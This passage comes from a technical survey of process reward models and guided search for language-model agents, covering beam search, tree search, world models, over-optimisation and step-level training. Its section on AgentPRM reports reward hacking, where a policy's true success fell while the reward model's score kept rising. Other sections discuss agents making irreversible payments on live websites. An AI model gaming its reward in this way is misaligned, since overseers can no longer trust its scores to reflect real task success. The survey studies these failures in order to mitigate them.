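| SciWorld, familiar cases | 67.4 | 70.2 | 75.3 |
| SciWorld, new cases | 53.0 | 57.6 | 66.4 |
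| ALFWorld, familiar cases | 60.0 | 62.1 | 77.9 |
| ALFWorld, new cases | 67.2 | 69.4 | 82.8 |

In one ALFWorld task, the fine-tuned agent cooled a lettuce, put it on the countertop as instructed, and then kept opening and closing the fridge until it ran out of steps. The agent with step scores stopped when the task was complete.

On WebShop, QLASS reached a reward of 70.3 with about 240,000 tokens, while choosing among whole attempts peaked at 68.4 with 400,000. That difference is small for 200 test tasks. The ALFWorld differences are much larger, but the baseline looks surprisingly weak. If an agent succeeds on 60 percent of independent attempts, six attempts will include at least one success more than 99 percent of the time. Lin and colleagues gained only 2 points from six attempts, so the attempts must have repeated nearly the same failures.

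*AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a very different result with a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B agent. Using a learned reward model to pick the best of five whole attempts raised the agent's success on ALFWorld from 71.6 to 94.8 percent. The advantage of choosing single steps over whole attempts is therefore probably smaller than the QLASS results suggest, at least where an agent can start again.

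### Beam search

Best-of-N commits the agent to one line of action. Beam search keeps several attempts going, so a mistake in one of them need not end the search. The version that Xia and colleagues use keeps five:

1. Sample 25 actions from the starting state.
2. Score the candidates and keep the best five.
3. Sample five next actions from each of the five resulting states, which gives 25 new candidates.
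4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all five attempts have ended.

This takes 25 calls to the policy and 25 to the reward model at every step, or 250 of each for a ten-step task. The larger search by Xi and colleagues takes 64 of each per step.

Step 2 pools candidates from up to five different pages, so their scores must be comparable across states. Training on sibling pairs alone doesn't guarantee this. Xia and colleagues avoid the problem by training their reward model to predict values from a tree search, using squared error.

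Beam search also needs copies of the environment. If two of the five best actions start from the same hotel page, the search has to continue from that page twice.

Xia and colleagues tested the method on nine agent tasks with an ordinary Llama-3-8B model. The average score was 52.7 for single attempts, 61.5 for the best of five whole attempts and 63.3 for beam search. Beam search made five times as many calls to the policy as the best of five for its 1.8-point gain, and it did worse on four of the nine tasks. Its advantage was clearer with an agent fine-tuned on three of the environments, where it added 4.3 points on WebShop, 1.5 on ALFWorld and 6.5 on SciWorld.

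### Best-first search with backtracking

Beam search moves all its attempts forward together and never returns to a state it has dropped. An agent that opens a promising hotel and finds only non-refundable rooms would do better to go back to the results page. Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, gave web agents this ability before anyone had trained a PRM for websites. Their method keeps a list of states that it has reached but not yet explored:

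1. Take the state with the highest priority from the list and score it.
2. If the score passes a threshold, or the search has used its budget of 20 states, return to the best state so far and stop searching.
3. Otherwise, choose five actions, carry out each one from this state, and add the resulting states to the list. Their priority is the score of the state they came from.
4. Go back to step 1.

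The search looks at most five actions ahead. New states inherit a score because scoring each one immediately would require more backtracking.

The scorer is GPT-4o with a prompt and no special training. It receives the instruction, the earlier actions and screenshots of the attempt, and rates the task as complete (1), incomplete but on track (0.5) or failing (0). A state's score is the average of 20 such ratings. Scores must be comparable across states, since the list mixes states from different branches. The fixed stopping threshold adds a stricter requirement, that a given score mean roughly the same chance of success everywhere.

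Koh and colleagues estimate that searching takes up to 20 times as many model calls as acting directly. Each call also produces many samples. To propose actions, the method draws 20 outputs from the policy and keeps the five most frequent actions. A search of 20 states can use up to 400 sampled actions and 400 judgements. Kim and colleagues estimate that tree search with GPT-4o on the 812 tasks of WebArena costs about $14,000, or $17 per task, and that judging with Web-Shepherd costs about a hundredth as much as with GPT-4o.

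Search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 15.0 to 19.2 percent on WebArena, and from 18.9 to 26.4 percent on VisualWebArena, a related set of 910 tasks that also involve images. Llama-3-70B gained more on VisualWebArena, from 7.6 to 16.7 percent. These rates are low by current standards, but Koh and colleagues' comparisons of different versions of the search, run on 200 VisualWebArena tasks, are still informative.

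| Scorer | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| No search | 24.5 |
| GPT-4o, one judgement | 28.5 |
| LLaVA (a smaller open model), 20 judgements | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o, 5 judgements | 32.5 |
| GPT-4o, 20 judgements | 37.0 |
| The environment's true reward | 43.5 |

Better scores gave better results, and averaging many noisy judgements accounted for more than half of the total gain. But even with perfect recognition of success, the agent failed on most tasks. A scorer can't help if no sequence of proposed actions within the search limits solves the task.

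Looking further ahead added less than choosing well among immediate actions. With five actions per state, the success rate was 32.0 percent when searching one step ahead, 35.0 percent with two steps and 37.0 percent with five. The standard error is more than 3 points, so only the gain from the first step of search is clear. At a depth of one step, trying three actions instead of five lowered the success rate from 32.0 to 26.0 percent, which suggests that the number of actions tried matters at least as much as depth.

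Koh and colleagues also used the same scorer to choose among whole attempts. Success levelled off at about 30 percent after seven attempts, while a search with a budget of five states reached 32 percent using roughly the computation of five attempts. Search therefore had a small advantage for similar computation, and the advantage grew only with a larger budget.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Best-first search scores a state once. Monte Carlo tree search returns to the same states many times and revises its estimates. Xia and colleagues use it to produce training values for their reward model, in rounds with four stages:

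1. *Selection*: start at the first state and follow the most promising actions until reaching a state that the tree hasn't yet expanded.
2. *Expansion*: sample up to five actions there and merge any that are identical.
3. *Simulation*: run the agent from each new state to the end of the task and record the reward.
4. *Backpropagation*: use these rewards to update the average value of every state on the path.

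During selection, the search chooses the state s with the highest value of

V(s) + c √(log N(parent) / (1 + N(s))),

where V is the average reward so far, N counts visits, and c determines how much the search favours states it has rarely visited. Xia and colleagues set c to 0.5. Suppose the search has visited the hotel results page ten times. It has tried the filter seven times with an average of 0.5, and scrolling once with an average of 0.3. The filter gets 0.5 + 0.5 × √(2.30/8) = 0.77 and scrolling 0.3 + 0.5 × √(2.30/2) = 0.84, so the search tries scrolling again. Scrolling has the lower average, but one visit isn't enough to dismiss it.

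With 40 rounds and five new actions in each, the search can need 200 runs to the end of the task. If each run took ten more steps, that would be 2,000 calls to the policy, though merging identical actions and reusing earlier runs reduces the number. A PRM can replace the simulation stage by scoring each new state directly, so each round needs only about five proposals and five scores. The scores then have to be comparable across states, as in beam search, which isn't necessary if the search runs every simulation to the end and uses the true reward.

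Such a search is easier to justify for training data than for a user's request. A developer runs it once, and the resulting model can guide every later choice. Xia and colleagues follow this plan, as Zhai and colleagues did before them, and use procedures that need less computation when the agent is running.

### When an action cannot be undone

Tree search requires returning to earlier states. Koh and colleagues do this by resetting the website and repeating the actions that led to the earlier state, because the browser's back button may lose the scroll position or text that the agent has typed. This only takes extra time on a resettable copy, but on the live hotel site, a reset doesn't refund a booking, and repeating the actions could make a second one.

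The search used by Koh and colleagues also has to carry out an action before scoring it, because the scorer judges the resulting page. For example, it would have to click "Book now" to score that action. They suggest training a classifier to recognise destructive actions and block them, or writing rules by hand to do this on known websites. The search could then explore freely up to the payment page and leave the last click to a stricter procedure. However, if the classifier misses even one payment button, the search could still cause harm. Agents that edit code repositories largely avoid this problem because they can work on a copy. *SWE-Shepherd* (2026) applies PRM guidance to such agents, using a reward model to score several candidate actions at each step.

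Instead of trying an action, an agent can also use a *world model*, which takes the current page and the action and predicts what will happen. A useful prediction for "Book now" would be that the site charges the user's card for a non-refundable room, and for the filter, that the site shows a shorter list of refundable offers. A judge can then compare the predicted outcomes before the agent acts.

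World models for the web usually learn to predict the next page or a summary of it. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* points out that an action leaves most of a page unchanged, while a summary may omit the one detail that matters. The paper trains a model with 8 billion parameters to write descriptions that distinguish the results of different actions. A separate language model reads the description and two real pages, one that followed the action and one that followed an alternative, and picks the page that the description fits. The world model gets a reward if that choice is correct.

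The training and test data contain 7,730 states from which earlier agents took several different actions. The judge picked the right page on 80.8 percent of the test states, compared with 62.9 percent before training and 50 percent for guessing. Two existing world models scored 74.5 and 70.2 percent. A version trained on the same data to reproduce the full page scored 47.8 percent.

On WebArena-Lite, GPT-4o completed 13.9 percent of tasks when it proposed a single action at each step. It completed 21.8 percent when it proposed five actions and picked one itself, and 28.5 percent when it also had a predicted result for each action. All three runs used the same software, so these figures are comparable, though not with those for WebArbiter and SurfPRM. The total gain, from 23 tasks to 47, is too large to be chance. The gain from adding predictions is less certain, because 11 tasks is only about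 1.4 standard errors.

Tests on recorded actions support the idea that predictions help a judge. The paper adds predicted results to a PRM that names a winner without written reasoning. On the three parts of WebPRMBench that don't resemble the PRM's training data, predictions from the new training method raise its BoN accuracy from 53 to 66 percent if every state counts equally. Predictions from WebWorld, an existing world model, raise it to 65 percent. The new method has a large advantage only on Mind2Web, which resembles the PRM's training data. Predicting results therefore helps in choosing actions, but it is less clear that the predictions have to come from this kind of training.

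The method requires five predictions per step in addition to the proposals and the choice. It also hasn't been tested where it would be most attractive, on live sites where a wrong click can cost money. The world model was trained on copies of the same websites that WebArena-Lite uses, so it could have learned how their buttons behave. A live hotel site would be new to it, and training data that agents collect on copies may do little to help it predict which buttons cost money elsewhere. If the model wrongly predicts that "Book now" opens a page with the cancellation terms, the judge may choose that button because checking the terms is sensible.

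### Written feedback instead of a choice

A judge can also give the agent feedback on an action so that the agent can revise it. This doesn't require a set of candidate actions or a way to return to earlier states. Kim and colleagues tried this with Web-Shepherd's feedback. When an action scored lower than the previous one, the agent received the feedback and revised the action. Web-Shepherd's checklist makes it possible to compare the two scores even though they come from different pages.

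In a sample of 30 successful and 30 failed attempts, Kim and colleagues found that Web-Shepherd's scores rose steadily in the successes and stayed fairly flat in the failures. A score that stops rising is therefore a reasonable sign that the agent needs help. With feedback, GPT-4o-mini's success rate on WebArena-Lite rose from 23.6 to 27.9 percent, a gain of seven tasks that could be due to chance. Letting Web-Shepherd choose among five proposed actions added 18 tasks. The agent's revision may be no better than its original proposal, whereas choosing among five gives Web-Shepherd alternatives whenever the proposals differ.

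Results for coding agents are stronger. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) trains small models as critics that comment on a coding agent's work while it runs. Without a critic, the six agents tested solved 3.0 to 21.6 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. A trained critic added 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points. Each run with a critic began with the same steps as the corresponding run without one, so differences in those early steps can't explain the gains. An untrained critic helped much less, which suggests that the content of the feedback matters, not just the interruption.

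The agents in this experiment had a lot of room to improve, and stronger agents may benefit less. The weakest agent avoided getting stuck in a loop in only 1.4 percent of its runs, so a comment that it is repeating itself could help it considerably. The critics were also trained on other problems from the code repositories used in the test, so they may work better on those repositories than on new ones.

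The timing of feedback is decisive for the hotel agent. Web-Shepherd's feedback arrives before the agent carries out an action, so it could still stop the agent from clicking "Book now". A critic that runs only after every few steps can prompt a coding agent to revert a bad edit, but the hotel agent may already have paid by then.

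## Why more search can make results worse

The searches on websites described so far were small, often with only five proposals per step. A larger search is more likely to include a good action, but also more likely to include a bad one that the PRM overrates. *Over-optimisation* means selecting so strongly for a flawed score that true quality falls while the score rises.

### How selection favours overrated candidates

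Suppose one candidate action has a true value of 0.6 and all the others have 0.4. The PRM scores each candidate at its true value plus random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.15. The highest of many such scores usually belongs to a candidate whose noise is positive, even though no single score is biased.

| Bad candidates | Average of their highest score | Chance that the good one scores highest | Chance of picking it at random |
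|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 83% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.55 | 60% | 20% |
| 9 | 0.62 | 45% | 10% |
| 49 | 0.74 | 21% | 2% |

The good candidate's score averages 0.6 however many rivals it has. Once there are seven bad candidates, their highest score averages more than that.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, put this into a formula. With n candidates, only one of them good, the noise lifts the highest bad score by about σ√(2 log(n − 1)), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If Δ is the gap in true value, the lift equals the gap when

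n = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²).

With Δ = 0.2, the limit is about 3 candidates. The exact averages cross at 8 candidates, because the approximation is accurate only for large pools. The limit's exponential growth matters more than its exact value, since halving the noise raises it from 3 to 36.

Dalal and colleagues' model doesn't show that search beyond this limit can do worse than taking a single sample, although they treat the limit that way. If only one of 50 candidates is good, a single random sample finds it 2 percent of the time, while the noisy PRM finds it 21 percent of the time. A larger pool may also contain more good candidates. With 10 good and 40 bad, the highest good score averages 0.83 and the highest bad score 0.72, so the larger pool helps.

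Sampling more candidates makes results worse when the PRM consistently overrates a particular kind of bad action. Suppose the hotel page has a "Secure this price" button that charges a non-refundable deposit. The policy suggests clicking it in only 2 percent of its proposals, but the PRM scores it above everything else. The agent then clicks it 10 percent of the time with five proposals per step, and 64 percent of the time with 50.

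### One wrong cut can end the search

Beam search makes such a selection at every step and never returns to an attempt it has dropped. Suppose every selection is between one good candidate and four bad ones, with the noise above. A search that keeps only the top candidate has a 22 percent chance of still having the good one after three selections. Keeping the top two raises that chance to 54 percent.

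Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, prove a lower bound on this risk. They call a partial solution viable if some continuation of it reaches the right answer. Suppose there are N⁺ viable and N⁻ non-viable candidates, and no viable one has an advantage of more than Γ before noise. A search that keeps only the top candidate then picks a non-viable one with probability at least

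Φ(a)^N⁺ × [1 − Φ(a + Γ/σ)^N⁻]

for any number a, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The first factor is the chance that no viable candidate has noise above aσ. The second is the chance that at least one non-viable candidate has enough noise to beat them all. In the example above, the best choice of a guarantees a failure rate of at least 19 percent with 4 bad candidates and 57 percent with 49. The exact rates are 40 and 79 percent.

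These risks multiply over a long solution, as errors do in trajectory accuracy. If the search has a 5 percent risk of losing its last viable candidate at each step, it has only a 36 percent chance of still having one after 20 steps. According to the paper's summary, bad partial solutions also become more likely to get spuriously high scores as reasoning gets deeper. But under the proof's assumption that the noise stays the same or shrinks with depth, only the accumulated risk grows.

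### Guided search against independent solutions

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) found an early sign of the problem in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. They tested a PaLM 2 model on 500 competition problems, sorted into five levels by how often the model solved them unaided. Beam search with a PRM beat best-of-N over whole solutions on harder questions and with small compute budgets, but did worse on easier questions and with large budgets. It likely did worse on easier questions because most proposals were already good, so the PRM could add little but could still mislead the search. On the hardest questions, extra computation helped very little.

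Snell and colleagues also found that even best-of-N could easily exploit a PRM trained on PRM800K. They suspected a mismatch between the solutions in that dataset, which GPT-4 had written, and those of their own model, so they trained their PRM on their model's rollouts instead.

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with sampling independent solutions. They used two 7-billion-parameter models and two kinds of scorer: a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data and a value model that predicts whether a partial solution will end in the right answer. They measured *coverage*, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution.

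On grade-school problems, PRM-guided search had coverage over 20 percentage points higher than independent sampling when each method produced one solution. The lead was gone by 16 solutions, and at 32 search was about 5 points behind. Search fell further behind on competition problems. The table shows the difference in coverage for one of the models, in percentage points.

| Difficulty level | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions |
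|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | +8.5 | −11.6 | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| 2 | +18.9 | −24.4 | +23.0 | −6.0 |
| 3 | +12.1 | −42.5 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
| 4 | +13.5 | −43.8 | +17.7 | −19.3 |
| 5 (hardest) | +2.5 | −37.8 | +7.0 | −23.9 |

The search fell behind even though it used more computation, sampling eight candidate steps for every solution it kept. The deficits at 32 solutions grew further when Yu and colleagues tested on a level they had left out of training. They also found that in 77 to 89 percent of the failed searches guided by the value model, the policy had proposed workable partial solutions but the search had dropped them all.

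However, coverage favours independent sampling because it doesn't measure how hard it is to pick out the one correct solution among 32. That is easy if a program can check the answer and hard otherwise. Solutions from one beam also tend to share their early steps, and therefore their early mistakes. This helps explain why search looks worst on hard problems here, while Snell and colleagues found it more useful on them when comparing the accuracy of a single final answer.

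In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) compared final answers. They paired a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with the PRM made for it and averaged the results over 23 sets of problems.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Best of 8 whole solutions, chosen by the PRM's last score | 72.7 |
| Beam search, keeping 4 | 71.9 |
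| Best of 6 candidates at each step | 71.6 |
| Majority vote among 8 solutions | 71.4 |
| Best of 20 candidates at each step | 71.2 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2 |
| Best-first search | 46.0 |
| At least one of 8 solutions correct | 79.8 |

Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search were statistically no worse than best-of-8, but they generated considerably more tokens for no gain. Raising the number of candidates per step from 6 to 20 didn't help either. Best-first search did poorly, which raises concerns about Koh and colleagues' web agent because it uses a related method. Best-first search has to compare partial solutions of different lengths, and the tested version stopped at the first finished solution.

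Cinquin and colleagues blame the PRM's unreliable scoring of unfinished solutions. The correlation between score and final correctness was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. They describe this as reliability falling with depth, although the scores are less reliable at early steps. Part of the difference is unavoidable because the outcome is still open early in a solution, so even a perfect estimate of the chance of success would correlate less with the result. The study covers only one model and one PRM.

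Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern for more PRMs in *GPRM*. They tested six existing PRMs, using each to choose either among eight whole solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model or among eight candidates at every step. All six gave worse results when choosing step by step, with average scores across six benchmarks 0.2 to 3.9 points lower.

A good scorer can still make a moderately wider search worthwhile. Dalal and colleagues ran beam search on 5,975 questions from mathematics, science, medicine and logic, with widths from 1 to 4 and up to 16 candidates per step. With the Math-Shepherd PRM, going from width 1 to width 4 raised the accuracy of three models by 3.4, 6.2 and 8.9 points. When the search used the models' own confidence in their text as the score, the same change left one model's accuracy unchanged and lowered the other two by 5.4 and 3.9 points. The experiment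 stopped at width 4 because of the computation required, so it doesn't show at what width accuracy would start to decline with PRM-guided search.

### Maximin search

Joo and Klabjan's remedy, from August 2026, leaves the PRM as it is and changes which candidates the search keeps. Ordinary beam search keeps the highest scores. If the PRM overrates one type of solution, near-copies of it can fill the whole beam. Maximin search keeps the set of candidates with the highest value of

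Σ s_i − B √(Σ K_ij),

where s_i is the PRM's score for candidate i, K_ij is the similarity of candidates i and j (1 if they are identical, near 0 if they are very different), and both sums run over the kept set. B says how wrong the PRM might be.

Suppose a search on the hotel site can keep two of three attempts. Two attempts open almost identical discount offers and score 0.70 and 0.68, with a similarity of 0.9. The third applies the filter and scores 0.62, with a similarity of 0.1 to each of the others. If B is 0.3, the two discount attempts have a combined value of 1.38 − 0.3 × √3.8 = 0.80. The higher-scoring discount attempt and the filter attempt have a combined value of 1.32 − 0.3 × √2.2 = 0.88, so the search keeps those two.

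Joo and Klabjan assume that the PRM makes similar errors on similar candidates, and B limits the overall size of the error. Under that assumption, the penalty B√(Σ K_ij) is exactly the largest total error the PRM can make on the kept set. Subtracting it gives the lowest total value the set could have, and the search maximises this minimum.

Choosing 16 of 64 candidates allows about 5 × 10¹⁴ different sets, so the algorithm approximates:

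1. Sample four next steps for each partial solution in the beam and score them.
2. Measure the similarity of every pair from the PRM's internal representation of the text.
3. Build a set one candidate at a time. In each round, work out how much each remaining candidate would add after the penalty, and pick one of the best at random.
4. Swap a kept candidate for a dropped one whenever this improves the set, up to 30 times.
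5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with several simplified versions of the penalty, and keep the set that is best under the original formula.

The true errors are unknown when the search runs, so Joo and Klabjan estimate B from how much the PRM's scores vary within each solution. The whole procedure adds less than 1 percent to the running time.

The penalty protects against errors that similar candidates share. It doesn't address the problem in the extreme-value argument, which is independent noise that can affect any candidate. Shared errors are probably the greater danger in practice, as with the "Secure this price" button.

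Joo and Klabjan tested the method with two small solvers on four mathematics benchmarks, with budgets of 16 and 64 solutions. They report average relative gains of 17 to 35 percent over ordinary PRM-guided beam search, but low baselines inflate these figures. On the 30 problems of a 2024 competition, one solver's accuracy rose from 8.9 to 16.7 percent, which is a relative gain of 88 percent but only seven more correct answers in 90 tries.

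The paper's results table shows average relative gains of 28 and 3 percent for one solver and 26 and 9 percent for the other, or about 17 percent overall, so the 35 percent figure doesn't follow from it. The text and the table are also inconsistent on one of the competition results. In absolute terms, maximin search beat ordinary beam search by 2.1 points on average and best-of-N over whole solutions by 1.4 points. It had the best result in 10 of 16 comparisons and tied for best in four more. Maximin search therefore gives a modest improvement with almost no extra computation, but nobody has yet shown that it works for agents.

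### Other ways to limit the damage

An ensemble averages the scores of several PRMs, which reduces noise. With four PRMs whose errors are independent, the standard deviation in the first example falls from 0.15 to 0.075, and the highest of 49 bad scores averages 0.57 instead of 0.74. If all four PRMs share half of the error variance, the standard deviation falls only to 0.12, and the highest bad score averages 0.67. PRMs trained on the same flawed labels are likely to share much of their error.

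*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) argued for ensembles based on tests with chatbot reward models. It used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement to detect when true quality fell. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) argues that running several reward models takes too much computation to be practical. It proposes a pessimistic correction for best-of-N that needs only one reward model and no retraining.

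In *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (2025), Yu, Li and Wang train a value model that gives each partial solution a range of plausible scores, which is wider for solutions unlike its training data. The search draws a random score from each candidate's range and keeps the candidate with the highest draw, then draws again until it has enough candidates. A candidate with a mediocre but uncertain score therefore has some chance of being kept. The table shows coverage on grade-school problems in percent.

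| Method | 1 solution | 8 solutions | 16 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 52.9 | 84.7 | 90.8 |
| Ordinary guided search | 75.4 | 84.0 | 85.8 |
| Uncertainty-aware search | 67.8 | 87.5 | 90.5 |

The new method removed almost all of the deficit at 16 solutions, but it did worse than ordinary search when only one solution was allowed, as is the case for an agent on a live website.

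*Less pruning.* A search can also depend less on the scores by keeping more candidates or choosing them partly at random. In their study of scaling flaws, Yu and colleagues had the search pick candidates at random, favoring those with higher scores. This kept a workable partial solution more often, by about 2 percentage points on grade-school problems and up to 12 on competition problems of a level left out of training. They measured only single selections and didn't report whether whole searches solved more problems.

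Zhang, Jiao and colleagues' own PRM completes each candidate solution before scoring the candidate step. With completion, step-by-step search averaged 55.0 percent, compared with 50.1 percent for choosing among whole solutions. Most of that gain came from one small benchmark, and step-by-step search did slightly worse on MATH. It also used 72 percent more tokens than the same search without completion.

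In *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) trained PRMs on 500, 3,000 and 7,086 mathematics questions. With more training data, beam search was more accurate and used fewer tokens. But when the same PRMs were used to choose among whole solutions, even the best PRM picked a correct one far less often than a perfect judge would.

A separate judge can check finished results, so that a high step score alone doesn't decide the answer. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) applies this to agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. A second agent with the same search tools tests each proposed answer and gives it a confidence score. This suits research questions, since looking something up again does no harm. But a check at the end can't recover a good attempt that the search has already dropped, or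 undo an action such as a payment.

### What should carry over to agents

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, but the basic calculation applies to any choice between noisy scores, including scores for an agent's clicks. The effect is limited when agents choose among only five proposals, but agent tasks are long, so errors have more chances to accumulate. The larger deficits on unfamiliar problems should also carry over to agents, which constantly encounter websites that were not in their PRM's training data. This may explain why GPT-4o appeared to do worse on GitLab when guided by SurfPRM, although the decline could also be due to chance.

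The claim that one wrong cut is fatal applies only partly to agents. A beam search cannot recover a solution it has dropped, but an agent that follows a single line of action can often undo a bad click with the back button. Once the agent has made a payment, though, it can't undo the mistake, and the claim holds.

Few experiments test agents directly. Xia and colleagues had reward models choose from increasing numbers of whole attempts at a set of planning puzzles. Results kept improving with their trained reward model, but began to get worse with an implicit reward model once there were many candidates. Choudhury found that best-of-N helped early versions of a text-game agent much more than later ones. He attributes this partly to over-optimisation and partly to the later versions having less room to improve. His clearest evidence of over-optimisation comes from training rather than search.

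Tool-using agents guided by weak PRMs performed worse than with no search. This shows that bad scores do harm, but not that more candidates increase the harm. The WebArena-Lite experiments can't test whether they do, because all of them used five proposals. A direct test would run the same web agent with 5, 20 and 50 proposals per step and record its success rate and destructive actions.

The mathematical results mostly show that guided search loses to best-of-N over whole solutions, but an agent on a live website often can't use that method because every attempt has real effects. Even in a sandbox, a program may be unable to save the environment's state and restore it later. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (2025) deals with such environments, and one of its methods is best-of-N over single steps. Unless a world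 model can predict the result, an agent on a live website can't complete a candidate before scoring it, because completing it means carrying it out.

For these agents, the relevant comparison is with a single unguided attempt, and guided search does better on that comparison in the same mathematical studies. In Zhang, Jiao and colleagues' experiments, the model solved 41.0 percent of problems without guidance. When an existing PRM chose among eight candidates at every step, the figure rose to between 42.8 and 49.4 percent for seven of the eight PRMs tested and fell to 40.4 percent for the other. Yu and colleagues also found that guided search did better at every difficulty level when each method produced one solution.

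The reply is weaker for agents that can start again, such as coding agents. It also doesn't justify generating many proposals per step on a live website. A set of fifty proposals is more likely than a smaller set to include a click on a payment button that the reward model overrates, and the agent has no second attempt to correct the mistake.

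## Training the agent on step scores

Guided search takes extra computation every time the agent acts, and it doesn't change the agent's policy. A developer can instead train the agent on step scores, so that the hasty hotel policy itself learns to apply the filter. The developer can turn the scores into preference pairs and train the policy directly on them with a DPO loss, or use the scores as rewards for reinforcement learning.

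### Training the policy on pairs

Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*, made their pairs from rollouts. They first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to imitate successful attempts by GPT-4, then looked for the steps at which the fine-tuned agent goes wrong:

1. Follow one of GPT-4's attempts up to some step, then let the agent continue alone to the end.
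2. Estimate the values of GPT-4's action and the agent's action at that step, with five rollouts each.
3. Record a pair if the agent's action has the lower value by more than a set margin and its attempt also ends with the lower reward.
4. Train on the pairs, then repeat with the improved agent, up to four times.

The chosen side of a pair is everything GPT-4 did from that step onwards, and the rejected side is everything the agent did from the same step. If the agent scrolls past the filter and later books the wrong room, training makes both actions less likely, even if only the booking did any damage.

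The loss combines DPO on these pairs, DPO on whole attempts, and ordinary imitation of the successful attempt. The imitation part is needed because DPO depends only on relative probabilities. Suppose training cuts the hotel policy's probability of clicking "Book now" from 0.5 to 0.1 and its probability of applying the filter from 0.3 to 0.2. With β = 1, the DPO loss on this pair still falls from 0.69 to 0.26, although the agent now applies the filter less often and mostly scrolls.

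The table shows average rewards on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | WebShop | Database queries | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 60.2 | 54.9 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| DPO on whole attempts | 67.4 | 57.2 | 68.6 | 72.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on step values | 64.0 | 60.2 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| All three losses | 71.3 | 61.3 | 70.3 | 74.7 |

Adding step-level pairs to DPO on whole attempts raised scores by about 4 points on the first two tasks, but the agent solved only two or three more games on each ALFWorld set. On WebShop, the score margin for recording a pair was 0.01, well within the noise of five rollouts, so some actions were probably rejected by chance.

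### A loop of rollouts, PRM and policy

The usual reinforcement learning methods for agents don't assign credit to individual steps. In *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), the agent attempts a task several times. Each attempt's advantage is its outcome reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every action in the attempt gets that advantage. If the hotel agent applies the filter and later books the wrong room, training makes it less likely to repeat either action.

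Choudhury uses a PRM to score each action instead. His method, AgentPRM, repeats three stages:

1. The current policy plays each training game several times. The label for an action in a state is the average final reward of all attempts that passed through it, so the game never has to restart from the middle.
2. A PRM learns to predict these labels with the cross-entropy loss.
3. The policy learns to choose actions that the PRM scores highly.

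The objective in the third stage is

E[Q(s, a)] − β KL(π ‖ π_prev),

where KL measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from those of the previous round's policy. The penalty refers to the previous round because the PRM has only learned from that policy's attempts. In practice, the policy proposes two responses in a recorded state, the PRM ranks them, and a DPO loss updates the policy. Preference pairs therefore reappear here, with the PRM as the labeller.

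A 3-billion-parameter Llama model's success rate on 134 unfamiliar ALFWorld games rose from 64.9 percent to 73.9, 85.8 and 88.1 percent over three rounds of training. GPT-4o reached 65.7 percent with the same prompt and no training. The last round added only three wins. Training the PRM on pairs instead of absolute values gave similar results, though the pairs came from fewer states, only those the agent had visited repeatedly.

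The PRM was only one reason the first round's gain was modest. With the same PRM, the agent's success rate peaked at 82 percent when half of the training states came from an expert's attempts, and at 84 percent when the prompt encouraged the agent to try different strategies.

Choudhury also observed *reward hacking*, in which a policy raises its reward without doing the task better. With a PRM trained on 10,000 attempts, the policy's success rate fell from 82 to 70 percent late in training while the PRM's average score kept rising. He trained several PRMs on different parts of the data to see if their scores would reveal the problem, but all the scores rose together. Retraining the PRM on the new policy's attempts helped, which is one reason to run the method as a loop.

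The InversePRM variant learns from expert demonstrations instead of outcome rewards. It trains the PRM to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's using the difference Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state and a′ is the agent's action there. This difference is the immediate reward that the two values imply. After two rounds, the agent succeeded in 86.6 percent of games, compared with 63.4 percent after plain imitation of the same expert.

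### Step rewards from whole attempts

Choudhury's labels depend on the same state recurring in several attempts, which is rare in open conversation or on a large website. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid this requirement in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*. Their method, iStar, learns from preferences between whole attempts and uses the implicit step rewards described earlier. It trains a second language model, the PRM, with DPO on pairs of better and worse attempts by the current agent. The log-ratio that scores each step compares the PRM with the latest snapshot of the agent. The PRM and the agent train in alternation, so the PRM always learns from the agent's recent behaviour.

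The advantage of an action then has two parts:

A(a_t) = A^E(τ) + α A^S(a_t).

A^E is the GRPO advantage of the whole attempt τ. A^S is the step's reward minus the average reward over all steps in the group, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. Liu and colleagues set α to 1. If two of eight hotel attempts succeed, each failed attempt has A^E = −0.58. Suppose one of the failed attempts included the filter step, and that step's reward was one standard deviation above average. Its total advantage is then −0.58 + 1 = +0.42, so training makes the step more likely even though the attempt failed.

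The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs. GiGPO assigns credit to each step without a PRM by comparing actions taken from the same state in different attempts. RLOO is closely related to GRPO.

| Method | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
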